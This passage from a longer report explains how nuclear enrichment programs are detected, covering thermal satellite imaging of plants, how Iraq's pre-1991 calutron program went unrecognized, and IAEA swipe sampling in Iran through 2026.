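The first large enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through porous barriers. The lighter molecules pass through only slightly more often, so reaching weapons grade takes about 4,000 stages, each with at least one compressor. The plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, covered 44 acres under one roof and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes these figures from a 2014 article by Kemp.

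Gas centrifuges instead spin the gas very fast, which pushes the heavier molecules outward. Engineers compare the two methods by the electricity they need per separative work unit (SWU), a measure of how much isotope separation a plant does. Diffusion takes 2,300 to 3,000 kilowatt-hours per SWU according to Zhang, and World Nuclear University (2025) gives the same upper figure. In 2001 Bernstein estimated that centrifuges need about a tenth as much electricity as diffusion, but modern centrifuges need about a fiftieth.

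Making 90 percent enriched uranium that contains 25 kg of uranium-235 takes about 5,400 SWU, starting from natural uranium and leaving waste that is 0.3 percent uranium-235. The table shows the average power this takes when spread over a year.

| Method | Energy needed | Average power for one significant quantity a year |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium reactor | 0.9 g of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat | 25 megawatts |
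| Gaseous diffusion | 2,400 kWh per SWU | 1.5 megawatts |
| Centrifuges, Bernstein's figure | 240 kWh per SWU | 0.15 megawatts |
| Modern centrifuges | 50 kWh per SWU | 0.03 megawatts |

The diffusion figure is somewhat artificial, because a plant with thousands of stages is bound to be large, but the centrifuge figure is realistic. Kemp wrote that a centrifuge plant making one bomb's worth of uranium a year could fit in a high-school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost as little as $20 million. It would give off about one eight-hundredth of the heat of a reactor that makes a bomb's worth of plutonium in the same time.

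A plant that small can also be built underground, as Iran did at Fordow, on a military reservation. Pabian reports that at Natanz, Iran's other underground plant, builders buried the utility lines, made the electrical substation look like a workshop and covered the vehicle entrance with a false warehouse. The Soviet Union also put three plutonium reactors inside a mountain, but it chose a site beside the Yenisei River, which could carry away their heat.

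### Tests on real enrichment plants

Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using commercial imaging satellites to detect the operation of plutonium-production reactors*, also tested whether Landsat could detect diffusion plants. Their main example, the plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, used 2,260 megawatts at full capacity, or about 6,000 watts per square meter of its three main buildings. In a thermal image from March 1994, all three roofs stood out clearly.

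Bernstein then measured the same roofs at 11 to 12°C above the average of the surrounding scene on a windy day in 1991, and 18 to 22°C above it on the calm day in 1994. For the calm day, he estimated that heat from inside the buildings accounted for about 14°C and the morning sun for 5°C.

By 1994 the operators of one of the three buildings had shut down 85 to 90 percent of its stages, yet its roof was still 18°C warmer than the surroundings and only 4°C cooler than the warmest of the three roofs. The supplier's image processing could account for as much as half of that 4°C. Bernstein had no image of the plant completely shut down, and he expected its roofs to look warm in sunshine even then. He concluded that thermal images could trigger an inspection or make inspections less frequent, but could not replace them.

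Smaller diffusion plants were harder to detect. Zhang found no clear sign of heat in a 1989 image of China's Lanzhou plant, whose main building was half as wide as the ground covered by one pixel of the Landsat camera then in use. The plant may also have been idle that day.

Zhang and von Hippel calculated that a satellite would need 20-meter pixels and a sensitivity of 0.1°C to detect centrifuge plants. KOMPSAT-3A has small enough pixels, but a very small plant may not give off enough heat to stand out. If Kemp's cafeteria measured 600 square meters, modern centrifuges would release about 50 watts per square meter, compared with Bernstein's figure of 330 watts per square meter for morning sunlight at Portsmouth. A night image would avoid the sunlight, but an ordinary heated building can lose about as much heat as the centrifuges produce.

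A larger centrifuge plant at Yongbyon did show some heat. Pabian describes a Landsat image from September 2014 with a warm spot about 60 meters across at one corner of the building. Sharper photographs showed six cooling units there and, in January 2014, nearby white patches that were probably frozen vapor. But analysts already knew what the building was, because the American scientist Siegfried Hecker had toured the plant in 2010. CSIS Beyond Parallel found that the building's heat in later images was often ambiguous or at odds with reports of its activity.

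By April 2026 North Korea had completed another building at Yongbyon that outsiders widely believe is an enrichment plant. CSIS Beyond Parallel's *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon Complete* (2026) lists its generators, fuel tanks and cooling units. A hospital or cold store might have the same equipment, but this building is much more suspicious because it stands 480 meters from a plutonium plant.

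The large diffusion plants, which thermal satellites could monitor best, have mostly closed. France replaced its plant with centrifuges that started commercial operation in 2011, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, and the last American diffusion plant stopped in 2013.

### The hotel in Shiraz

In 2009, satellite photographs showed a large round concrete foundation near Shiraz in southwestern Iran. It resembled the early stages of Iran's 40-megawatt reactor at Arak, which satellites had photographed in 2005. Both sites had a tower crane and a concrete-mixing plant. The location was also consistent with a reactor, because Iran had told the IAEA that it planned a 10-megawatt research reactor in Shiraz.

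The foundation was for a 30-story cylindrical hotel. Pabian presents it as a mistake an analyst could easily have made, and does not report that anyone accused Iran over it. Construction websites, labels on internet maps and ground-level photographs posted online would all have settled the question quickly. Older satellite images showed that the site had been an amusement park in 2005. By 2014 the nearly finished hotel stood next to a large shopping mall.

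Thermal images would not have helped in 2009, because a reactor gives off no fission heat until it starts. Waiting would have worked, since a hotel and a reactor look less alike as construction proceeds. But waiting does not help with centrifuge plants, which can look like ordinary factories even when finished. In northeastern Syria, a building suspected of being a centrifuge plant turned out to be a cotton-spinning mill. Part of the evidence came from a German journalist's interview with the engineer who had built it.

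### Knowing where to look

Satellite images can show where a building is, how large it is, roughly when construction began and sometimes whether it contains a large heat source. Determining its purpose usually requires other evidence. CSIS Beyond Parallel notes that a thermal image cannot distinguish a reactor undergoing maintenance from one making plutonium for weapons.

Analysts also need other sources to tell them where to look. Stanford HAI says that commercial satellites photograph millions of square kilometers a day at high resolution, while a human analyst can review about 100. At that rate, one analyst working 250 days a year would need about 66 years to examine Iran once. Software that flags new roads and buildings can shorten the work, but it also flags ordinary construction, such as new warehouses. The IAEA is reportedly not allowed to search whole countries systematically, and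 uses images to follow up information about particular places.

The Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007 had appeared in public satellite images for about six years without being recognized. Its builders sank much of it below ground, buried the utility lines and gave it a false exterior resembling the old Byzantine forts nearby. It had not yet started to release heat. Researchers later used archived low-resolution images from those satellites to date the start of construction to about July 2001.

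## Iraq before 1991: large signatures that went unrecognized

Iraq's main enrichment plant, at Tarmiya, 45 km north of Baghdad, was far larger than the Syrian reactor and had no false exterior. American photo interpreters looked at it before the 1991 Gulf War and took it for just another industrial complex, as David Kay, who led three of the postwar inspections, recalled in *Iraqi Inspections* (1993).

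The plant used electromagnetic separation. Each machine turned uranium into a beam of charged atoms, called ions, and bent the beam with a magnet. The lighter uranium-235 ions followed a slightly tighter curve than the uranium-238 ions and landed in a different collector. The radius of the curve is proportional to the square root of the mass, so the two radii differ by only about 0.6 percent. In Iraq's main machines, which had a beam radius of 1.2 meters, the difference was less than 8 mm.

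Separating the beams by even that much takes a large magnet. Each machine also handles very little uranium, because an intense beam spreads out and the isotopes mix again. By the figures in Albright's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997), one of the main machines, working as designed, would have collected about 2 kg of uranium a month, only 14 grams of it uranium-235. A bomb program therefore needs dozens of machines, long halls to hold them and a great deal of electricity.

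The United States developed such machines, called calutrons, during the Manhattan Project and used them to enrich the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. It soon replaced them with gaseous diffusion, which was more efficient.

### What Iraq built

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, and by the end of that year Iraq had decided to enrich uranium in secret. Its scientists ranked electromagnetic separation first, for reasons listed by Albright, who took part in the later inspections. The method was well described in published literature, and the main equipment was not on export control lists. The machines stand still, which suited inexperienced engineers better than fast-spinning centrifuges, and when one breaks down the others keep working. Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors, report in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that Iraq also had hydroelectric capacity that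 stood idle much of the time.

Development began in 1982 at Tuwaitha, Iraq's declared nuclear research center near Baghdad. In April 1987 Iraq hired a Yugoslav firm to construct the buildings at Tarmiya. Late that year it decided to build a copy at Ash Sharqat, about 200 km northwest of Baghdad, using only Iraqi builders. According to Albright, Iraq wanted two plants so that one might survive if an enemy found and destroyed the other.

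Iraq planned to install 70 large machines and 20 smaller ones at Tarmiya. Davis and Kay describe a main hall of 80 by 120 meters, flanked by two buildings with about 130 one-megawatt transformers. One magnet with its coil measured about 5.5 meters across and weighed more than 50 tons.

The substation could supply 175 megawatts. If the plant had drawn all of it, it would have given off nearly six times as much heat as a 30-megawatt reactor, which can make enough plutonium for one bomb in a year. But by January 1991 Iraq had installed only 8 of the 90 machines, and none at Ash Sharqat, where construction was 80 to 90 percent complete. Iraq already had the halls, transformers and magnets, but it was not yet producing most of the heat.

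The machines had made very little enriched uranium by then. The table gives Iraq's declared totals, as Albright reports them, and the uranium-235 content calculated from those totals.

| Site | Enriched uranium produced | Average enrichment | Uranium-235 content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuwaitha, 1988–1990 | 640 g | 7.2% | 46 g |
| Tarmiya, 1990 | 685 g | 4% | 27 g |

The total of 73 grams of uranium-235 is about 0.3 percent of the 25 kg in a significant quantity. In their best month, November 1990, the eight machines at Tarmiya ran at about 5 percent of their design output. At that rate, collecting 25 kg of uranium-235 would have taken almost 350 years.

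Early estimates were more alarming than later ones. Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. Inspectors had at first taken Iraq's figure of 35 percent "availability" for the Tuwaitha machines to mean that they ran at full output 35 percent of the time. Monthly reports that inspectors seized in September 1991 showed the true share in 1990 was about 15 percent. Albright concluded that Iraq could not have met its target of a first 15 kg of weapons-grade uranium before mid-1993, or before 1992 if it had started with partly enriched uranium. He thought a further delay of a year or two was likely.

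In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq began a faster route, a crash program to make one bomb from the highly enriched fuel of its inspected reactors. American analysts had said that year that Iraq might build a single crude device in under a year, which was roughly right for that route, although they had missed the factories.

### Why nobody recognized it

Most experts expected Iraq to use centrifuges. American analysts had discounted calutrons because the method had proved slow and inefficient in the 1940s, according to the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991). Davis and Kay call this a "major prewar intelligence error" and say the IAEA and independent experts made it too. Kay calls the habit mirror imaging, which means assuming that other countries will do things the way one's own does. Inspectors did it even after the war. At Al Atheer,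 where Iraq planned to develop its bomb, an inspector from an American weapons laboratory told Kay that the site could not be what Kay thought, because work with radioactive material there would break American workplace safety rules.

The analysts were right that the method is inefficient, as the low output of Iraq's machines showed. But they wrongly assumed that inefficiency would deter a country that had plenty of power and mainly wanted a method it could build itself. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, adds that computers and particle accelerators had improved the underlying technology a good deal since 1945.

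Iraq's purchases revealed little about its calutron program. The United States had declassified much of the calutron technology after the Second World War, and any research laboratory could buy the parts. The Iraqi State Electric Establishment ordered the iron magnet cores from a European foundry in a rough shape to avoid suspicion, and Iraqi plants machined them to their final form. Davis and Kay leave open whether the large number of parts should have alerted someone. Export controls might not have helped much, since Iraq obtained controlled steel and rotors for its centrifuge program, apparently without difficulty.

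International inspectors saw only what Iraq had declared. They visited Tuwaitha twice a year, but Thorne says the facilities they inspected took up little more than a quarter of the site. From 1987, separators were running in another building there. The Wisconsin Project, an American group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, notes that the IAEA regularly rated Iraq's compliance as "exemplary." According to Kay, Saddam Hussein asked the program's scientific head, Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, whether staying in the Non-Proliferation Treaty would hinder the secret work, and Jaffar said it would have no effect.

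Satellite images showed Tarmiya, and a weak report from a human source had named it as a possible nuclear site. But the photo interpreters saw no security fence, antiaircraft guns or power lines, so they doubted the report.

Iraq had hidden all of those things or made them unnecessary. Power came in through a buried line. Kay says it ran for 25 km, Davis and Kay say several kilometers, and Albright puts the substation half a kilometer away, though they may be describing different stretches of cable. The site needed no fence of its own because it lay inside a large military exclusion zone. The chemical buildings also had massive air filters that would have kept uranium dust from escaping.

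The evidence for these explanations varies in strength. Inspectors saw the cables, filters and magnets themselves, and written rules set the limits on inspections. This report's only evidence of what intelligence analysts believed before the war comes from officials and inspectors who spoke after the discovery, though their accounts agree. Iraq's motive for burying the cables is an inference, though a straightforward one. Kay alone says that Iraq had learned how American satellites worked, partly from secrets sold to the Soviet Union and partly from intelligence that Washington shared during Iraq's war with Iran. Davis and Kay also suggest, more tentatively, that American sympathy for Iraq in that war may have helped it.

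### How the program came to light

By one account, the discovery began before the war. Iraq held foreigners as hostages at important sites in late 1990, and American laboratories reportedly found traces of altered uranium on the clothing of some who had been at Tuwaitha. This account is hard to assess because neither Davis and Kay nor Thorne mentions it. The first inspectors still went to Iraq in May 1991 to look for centrifuges, so any result the laboratories had by then had not changed the search.

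The first well-documented breakthrough came by accident early in the air war, in January 1991, when an American pilot with bombs or rockets left over from another mission hit the largest building at Tarmiya. Photographs taken about 48 hours later showed five huge cranes, more than 100 people, and objects like giant frisbees being removed from the wreckage. Military planners did not know what the objects were, but Iraq's reaction convinced them that the site mattered, and they had it destroyed. They also bombed Ash Sharqat because its buildings were identical to Tarmiya's.

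The first inspection team arrived on 14 May. At Tarmiya it found stripped buildings, but also an enormous electrical supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets. Iraq said the site made transformers, which did not fit what the team had found. The team ruled out centrifuges and missile production, but left on 22 May without knowing the plant's purpose.

During that visit an Iraqi defector said he had worked as an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic separation project. Just after the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha and taking them away. Before the next inspection began on 22 June, veterans of the wartime American calutron program studied the first team's photographs of the buildings at Tarmiya. Thorne says these sources together began to give a far clearer picture.

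The second team set out to find the discs. On 23 June guards at a military camp at Abu Ghraib turned the inspectors away, but the inspectors photographed crates through a fence. When Iraq let them in three days later, the camp was empty. An American satellite had recorded cranes loading the discs onto tank transporters, and Washington told Kay in a coded message where the discs had gone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Inspectors' Work, Ties to U.S. Shrouded in Mystery* (1992).

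On 28 June the team arrived without notice at another camp, near Fallujah. Guards refused to let it in, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back gate. Others drove about 30 km around the camp to catch up with the convoy. They photographed nearly a hundred trucks, many with loads only partly covered, while Iraqi security men fired shots. On 7 July Iraq declared its electromagnetic program, its work on centrifuges and chemical enrichment, and nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported.

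The defector named the process. Analysts had seen discs in photographs in January and again in May, but could not tell from the pictures alone that they were magnets. The defector could have been lying or exaggerating, and Iraq could have denied everything he said. But inspectors had independently noted the electrical supply at Tarmiya as an anomaly, which supported his account. The photographs from Fallujah then made his account very difficult to deny.

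Laboratory analysis of dust from the sites, which the next section covers, probably did more to confirm the discovery than to make it. Iraq made its declaration at the very start of the third inspection, so chemists could have had results only from the 83 environmental and construction samples collected during the first two.

### Expectation or access

Electromagnetic separation on a useful scale requires large magnets and a large power supply. The people looking at the Iraqi plant did not attribute what they saw to electromagnetic separation because they had already ruled it out.

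More evidence of the same kind might not have helped, because the conclusion also depends on the analyst's starting odds. In the earlier screening example, each alarm multiplied the odds by 90, so two independent alarms multiplied them by 8,100. An analyst who started with odds of 1 to 1,000 that a site held calutrons would reach about 8 to 1 after two alarms. An analyst who thought the idea absurd and started at 1 to 10 million would reach only about 1 to 1,200, and would look for some other explanation.

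Something similar happened with the dust samples, which contained uranium with so little uranium-235 left that only magnets or lasers could have produced it. Few people believed Iraq was ahead of the West in laser enrichment, yet the Office of Technology Assessment reports that experts still took a while to accept that anyone would use the old method, magnets.

Inspectors' access probably mattered more than their expectations. IAEA staff told the Office of Technology Assessment that routine environmental sampling in the 1980s would easily have revealed the work. They were probably right about Tuwaitha, where the calutrons stood on a site that inspectors already visited. Altered uranium in the dust would have shown that Iraq was enriching uranium, whatever the inspectors thought of calutrons, and anyone who entered the right building would have seen the magnets.

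This argument is less convincing for Tarmiya. Inspectors would have had no reason to visit an undeclared site there unless somebody pointed it out, and the people best placed to do so had looked at the images and seen ordinary industry. The visit of May 1991 only partly tested what access alone could do, because Iraq had removed the machines. The team walked through the buildings and noticed the strange power supply, but it did not identify the process until others suggested what it might be. The Office of Technology Assessment also points out that if Iraq had expected sampling at Tuwaitha, it might have put the early machines somewhere else. That would have cost more and perhaps exposed the work in other ways.

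Fainberg (1993), in *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards*, describes the Iraqi effort as suspected but "grossly underestimated and misunderstood." That fits both explanations, because the suspicion never became specific enough to get inspectors into a particular site. The IAEA already had the authority to request special inspections of undeclared sites but had never used it. Davis and Kay found no record that any treaty member had asked for one in Iraq or offered information to justify it.

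## Uranium dust: swipe sampling and the particles found in Iran

In the early 1990s, inspectors at a bombed nuclear plant in Iraq wiped the wreckage with cotton cloths and sent the cloths to laboratories, because they could not weigh material or check it against records. Dixit (2016) reports in *Swipe check*, an article in the IAEA's magazine, that the cloths carried every grade of uranium from depleted, which has less uranium-235 than natural uranium, to highly enriched. American laboratories had reportedly found altered uranium in the same way on hostages' clothing. The IAEA now takes swipe samples routinely, mainly to check for undeclared nuclear work.

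### Why the dust stays

The dust from an enrichment plant forms when leaked uranium hexafluoride gas (UF6) meets moisture in the air:

UF6 + 2 H2O → UO2F2 + 4 HF

The first product, uranyl fluoride, is a solid that forms particles around a micrometer across, about a hundredth the width of a hair. Cutting uranium metal and grinding fuel pellets also produce particles. The particles settle on walls and machines, lodge in cracks, and travel on shoes and tools.

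A uranium particle one micrometer across weighs a few trillionths of a gram and contains roughly 10 billion uranium atoms. If a workshop loses one milligram of uranium as particles this size, it scatters about 250 million of them, and cleaners who remove 99.9 percent still leave 250,000 behind. Paint and detergent don't change the particles' isotope mix, and time barely does, because uranium-235 has a half-life of 700 million years.

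Uranium dust therefore does well on three of the five tests for an unavoidable signature. Handling uranium almost always produces it, filters cannot keep it off a building's surfaces, and enriched particles have almost no natural source. But it does badly on reach. Most of it stays in or near the building, so someone has to go there to take swipe samples.

### From the cloth to a result

The IAEA packs its sampling kits in a clean room at Seibersdorf in Austria, which staff enter through air showers. According to Dixit, each kit contains two pairs of latex gloves, 6 to 10 cotton swipes and bags. The inspector opens the kit only at the place to be sampled, wipes several surfaces and seals the swipes in two layers of bags. These steps guard against the kind of contamination that spoiled some Iraqi samples. Duplicate swipes from one place let the IAEA compare results from different laboratories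 and keep some material in reserve.

At Seibersdorf, staff replace the labels so that analysts cannot tell which country a cloth came from. They screen the cloth by measuring its gamma rays and X-rays, which shows the main elements and radioactive isotopes without damaging the sample. Then they send samples to other laboratories, along with disguised control samples to test their accuracy. In 2016 the network had 19 of these laboratories, and Seibersdorf analyzed more than 300 samples a year. A 2017 version of the article, IAEA's *Swipe Check*, gave the Seibersdorf figure as 400.

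Laboratories analyze the samples in two ways. Bulk analysis measures the combined uranium on a cloth, which can hide a small amount of unusual material. If a cloth holds 999 particles of natural uranium and one particle of the same size enriched to 90 percent, the average is about 0.8 percent, barely above the natural 0.7. Particle analysis measures particles individually and would detect the enriched one.

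In the most common form of particle analysis, a technician sucks dust from the cloth onto a small disc and scans the disc with a beam of ions. The beam knocks atoms off each particle, and a magnet sorts the charged ones by mass, as in Iraq's calutrons. Even if the instrument registers only one atom in a hundred, a particle of natural uranium yields about 700,000 counts of uranium-235, enough to measure its ratio to uranium-238 precisely.

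The whole process takes weeks or months. In Iran in 2003, the IAEA got results from one important set of swipes in about five weeks, but its first results from another site took up to three months.

### What isotope ratios can and cannot show

| Measurement | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Uranium-235 compared with uranium-238 | How far someone enriched or depleted the uranium |
| Uranium-236 | Whether the starting material had been in a reactor, since this isotope is almost absent from nature |
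| Uranium-234 | Sometimes, which ore the uranium came from |
| Products of radioactive decay | Sometimes, how long ago someone last purified the material |

Age is the hardest of these to measure in a single particle. Uranium-234 decays into thorium-230 with a half-life of about 245,000 years, so the amount of thorium shows how much time has passed since purification. After 20 years, a one-micrometer particle of weapons-grade uranium contains about 5,600 thorium atoms. A particle of the same size and age at 4 percent enrichment contains about 200, and an instrument might detect two of them.

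Plutonium is easier to date because one of its isotopes, plutonium-241, has a half-life of 14 years. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990. Swipes from its laboratory contained plutonium of several ages, which pointed to at least three separations.

None of these measurements shows how much material a site handled, because a plant that makes a gram can leave the same particles as one that makes a ton. They also don't show when a particle arrived, because a machine can bring in old dust. And they can't establish what the uranium was for, since some research and naval reactors also use highly enriched fuel.

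A swipe sample with no uranium particles is weak evidence of innocence. In December 2003 inspectors swiped two instruments at Karaj, near Tehran, and found no uranium particles on either, though Iran admitted using both to measure enrichment in its laser program.

### The right to take samples

Swipe samples had shown that North Korea's declaration was false, so in February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two sites that it suspected held undeclared waste. North Korea refused to let inspectors in, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

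That year the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2, so named because its proposals were due within two years. The agency tested environmental sampling in several countries and divided its proposals into those that existing agreements allowed and those that needed countries' consent. In 1995 the IAEA's board endorsed the first group, which included taking swipes wherever inspectors already had access.

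The second group became the Model Additional Protocol, which the board approved in May 1997. A country that accepts such a protocol declares much more about its nuclear work and gives inspectors "complementary access" beyond the usual rooms, generally at 24 hours' notice. The IAEA may also name any other location in the country and ask to take samples there. If the country cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the request at an adjacent location or by other means.

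The protocol is voluntary. Iran signed one in December 2003 but never brought it into force. It applied the terms until February 2006, and again from January 2016 to February 2021, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

### Natanz and Kalaye Electric

Public reports in August 2002, not swipes, led to the discovery of Iran's enrichment program. The reports prompted the IAEA to ask questions, and in February 2003 Iran acknowledged that it was building two centrifuge plants at Natanz. It said that its scientists had been developing the centrifuges since 1997 from published information and had never tested them with nuclear material.

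The IAEA described what followed in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, issued in August 2003, and in reports under the same title in November 2003 and November 2004. Inspectors began taking baseline samples at the smaller Natanz plant in March 2003, before Iran fed any uranium into it. On 11 June the IAEA gave Iran the first results. Swipes from the plant's chemical traps, which catch stray uranium gas, held particles of highly enriched uranium.

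The plant did not start its first centrifuge until 25 June, so it could not have made the particles. Iran might have enriched the uranium somewhere else, imported it, or bought used equipment with the dust already on it. Each possibility contradicted something Iran had said in February, so its declaration was false unless the samples were contaminated.

In August Iran blamed the particles on imported centrifuge parts. It also changed its account of the program's history, saying it had decided in 1985 to enrich uranium and had received centrifuge drawings from a foreign intermediary around 1987.

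The excuse was somewhat plausible. Inspectors had also found undeclared depleted uranium at a research reactor and an isotope laboratory in Tehran, and Iran suggested that it came from shielded containers supplied by other countries. The IAEA compared the particles with samples from those countries and concluded that the containers could have been the source.

Meanwhile, the IAEA was trying to take swipes at a workshop in Tehran belonging to the Kalaye Electric Company, where Iran admitted making centrifuge parts. In March Iranian officials refused to open one building, saying that it was a storeroom and that they had no keys. They also refused to allow sampling that month and again in July. By the time inspectors took samples, between 9 and 12 August, workers had removed walls from the building and repainted large areas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic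 Steps, Agency Says*. Iran said it was turning a storeroom into a laboratory.

The renovation did not remove all the dust. On 16 September the IAEA told Iran that the swipes held particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that did not match its declared stocks. On 21 October Iran admitted testing centrifuges at Kalaye with uranium gas in 1999 and 2002. The tests used 1.9 kg of gas that Iran had previously said might have leaked through faulty valves, and Iran said they reached an enrichment of 1.2 percent.

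Iran faced other pressure besides the swipe results. IAEA centrifuge experts had already concluded that nobody could have developed the Natanz machines without testing them with uranium gas, and the agency had challenged the story about the valves. On 12 September, its board had given Iran until the end of October to cooperate fully. The highly enriched particles alone did not prove that Iran had run the tests, because they could have arrived on imported parts.

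Iran had denied making uranium tetrafluoride, an intermediate step toward the gas used in enrichment. In July 2003 analysts found a depleted form of it in waste from a Tehran laboratory, which led Iran to acknowledge experiments with the compound in August.

The IAEA later concluded that Iran had renovated Kalaye to keep inspectors from detecting the use of nuclear material. The renovation didn't hide that enriched uranium had been there, but it made the particles harder to interpret because inspectors could no longer see the centrifuges in place or sample around them. In early October, Iranian officials said they had scrapped the Kalaye centrifuges, but at the end of the month they presented the machines, which had been stored at another site.

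### The 36 and 54 percent particles

By November 2004 the IAEA had taken about 300 samples at places where Iran had made, used or stored centrifuge parts. The particles fell into several groups.

| Finding | Where inspectors found it |
|---|---|
| Mostly low enriched uranium | Parts made in Iran |
| Both low and highly enriched uranium | Imported parts |
| Particles near 36 percent (32 to 38) | Mainly one room at Kalaye, and balancing machines moved from there |
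| Particles near 54 percent (50 to 60) | Imported parts and rotors built with them; some at Kalaye and in the Natanz traps |
| Enrichment up to about 70 percent, with almost no depleted uranium | Imported parts, Kalaye and its balancing machines |

The pattern partly supported Iran's explanation. The highly enriched particles were on imported parts, while parts made in Iran could have picked up their lighter contamination from shared quality-control equipment. Many particles also contained extra uranium-236, a sign that the starting material had come from used reactor fuel. Some samples provided by a possible supplier country also had extra uranium-236, but at a different level.

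The swipes found hardly any depleted uranium. This also seems to support Iran's account, since an enrichment plant produces far more depleted waste than product, but the tests Iran admitted running at Kalaye would have produced some depleted uranium too.

The 36 percent particles were the hardest to explain. They were concentrated in one room, as they might be if someone had worked with the material there, and information from the main supplier country suggested that not all the highly enriched particles came from that country. They could still have come from another country, since many Soviet-designed research reactors used 36 percent fuel. The IAEA judged that the data tended "on balance" to support Iran's account of much of the contamination, but it kept investigating whether Iran had secretly enriched or imported the uranium.

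The agency needed dust from the supplier to settle the question. The IAEA reported that in January 2005 inspectors took samples at places outside Iran where the parts had been stored. On 21 May another country sent the agency some centrifuge components. Goldschmidt (2005), the IAEA's head of safeguards, expected analyzing swipes from them to take about two months. He did not name the country, but it was Pakistan, whose scientist A. Q. Khan had run the network that supplied Iran.

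In September 2005, ElBaradei credited Pakistan's "active cooperation" and said the results tended to support a foreign origin for most of the highly enriched particles (*Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors*). Two months later, the IAEA (2005) was still analyzing the low enriched particles and some of the highly enriched ones.

The dust disproved Iran's declaration of February 2003 and largely supported the explanation Iran gave that August. But the comparison with Pakistan's parts could not show that Iran had never made highly enriched uranium. The used equipment had brought in highly enriched particles, which would normally be almost absent. If Iran had made a little uranium enriched to 54 percent, those particles might have been hard to pick out among the imported ones.

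### Fordow and the undeclared sites

On 21 January 2023, inspectors arrived unannounced at Fordow, Iran's enrichment plant inside a mountain, and found that Iran had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges without telling the IAEA. The next day they collected swipes at the point where operators sample the product. Some particles were enriched to 83.7 percent, although Iran had declared that it was enriching to 60 percent.

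Iran said that unintended fluctuations in enrichment could have occurred while it was starting 60 percent production in November 2022 or changing a feed cylinder. This is plausible because centrifuges can enrich uranium further when less gas flows into them. A particle weighing trillionths of a gram could have come from such a spike or from deliberate production. Inspectors needed to check the product itself to tell which, and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in March that they had found no accumulation at the higher level. In May the agency said its information was not inconsistent with Iran's explanation and that it had no further questions at that stage.

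Since 2019 the IAEA has also reported uranium particles at places Iran never declared as nuclear sites. The first was a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, which Israel's prime minister had publicly named in September 2018. Iran removed the containers stored there before inspectors took samples in February 2019, but the swipes still contained processed natural uranium. Later analysis found particles with an altered isotope mix.

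In early 2020 the agency asked to sample two more sites, Varamin and Marivan. Iran refused for months, then agreed on 26 August. According to Crisis Group, inspectors sampled one site soon afterward and planned to visit the other later in September. Both sets of samples contained processed uranium, even though the suspected work dated from around 2003.

Removing soil from a site can hide traces of nuclear material better than cleaning a building. Iran demolished a suspected site at Lavizan-Shian in Tehran and took away soil before inspectors arrived in 2004. The inspectors' samples contained no nuclear material, but the IAEA warned that clearing the site would have made any traces very difficult to detect.

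In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared material. The agency also drew on documents and satellite images to reach this conclusion. On 12 June its board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement.

### After the attacks of June 2025

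Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month. Another round of attacks began on 28 February 2026.

| Period | Where inspectors could go |
|---|---|
| Mid-June to late August 2025 | Nowhere |
| Late August 2025 to February 2026 | 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities, at least once each |
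| March to mid-November 2026 | Only the Bushehr nuclear power plant |

The exception in the second period was a power plant that was in early construction and held no nuclear material. Inspectors entered none of the bombed sites in any of these periods. Those sites include Fordow and the Natanz plants, where the most informative enrichment dust would be.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) notes that Iran has allowed no complementary access, which lets inspectors visit undeclared sites, since it stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. Inspectors have not seen the workshops that make centrifuge parts since then. If Iran had set up another secret site like Kalaye in 2022, the IAEA would have had no practical way to take swipe samples there.

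Satellite images have not replaced inspections. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) describes regular vehicle movements outside tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency also saw activity at Natanz and Fordow but said it could not confirm what the activity was without going there.

Inspectors cannot take swipe samples at one Iranian enrichment plant because they do not know exactly where it is. Iran told the IAEA about the new plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began first. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported in November 2026 that the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believed it was in the tunnels at Isfahan.

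Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the United States is threatening to attack again (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). At a board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, 2026).

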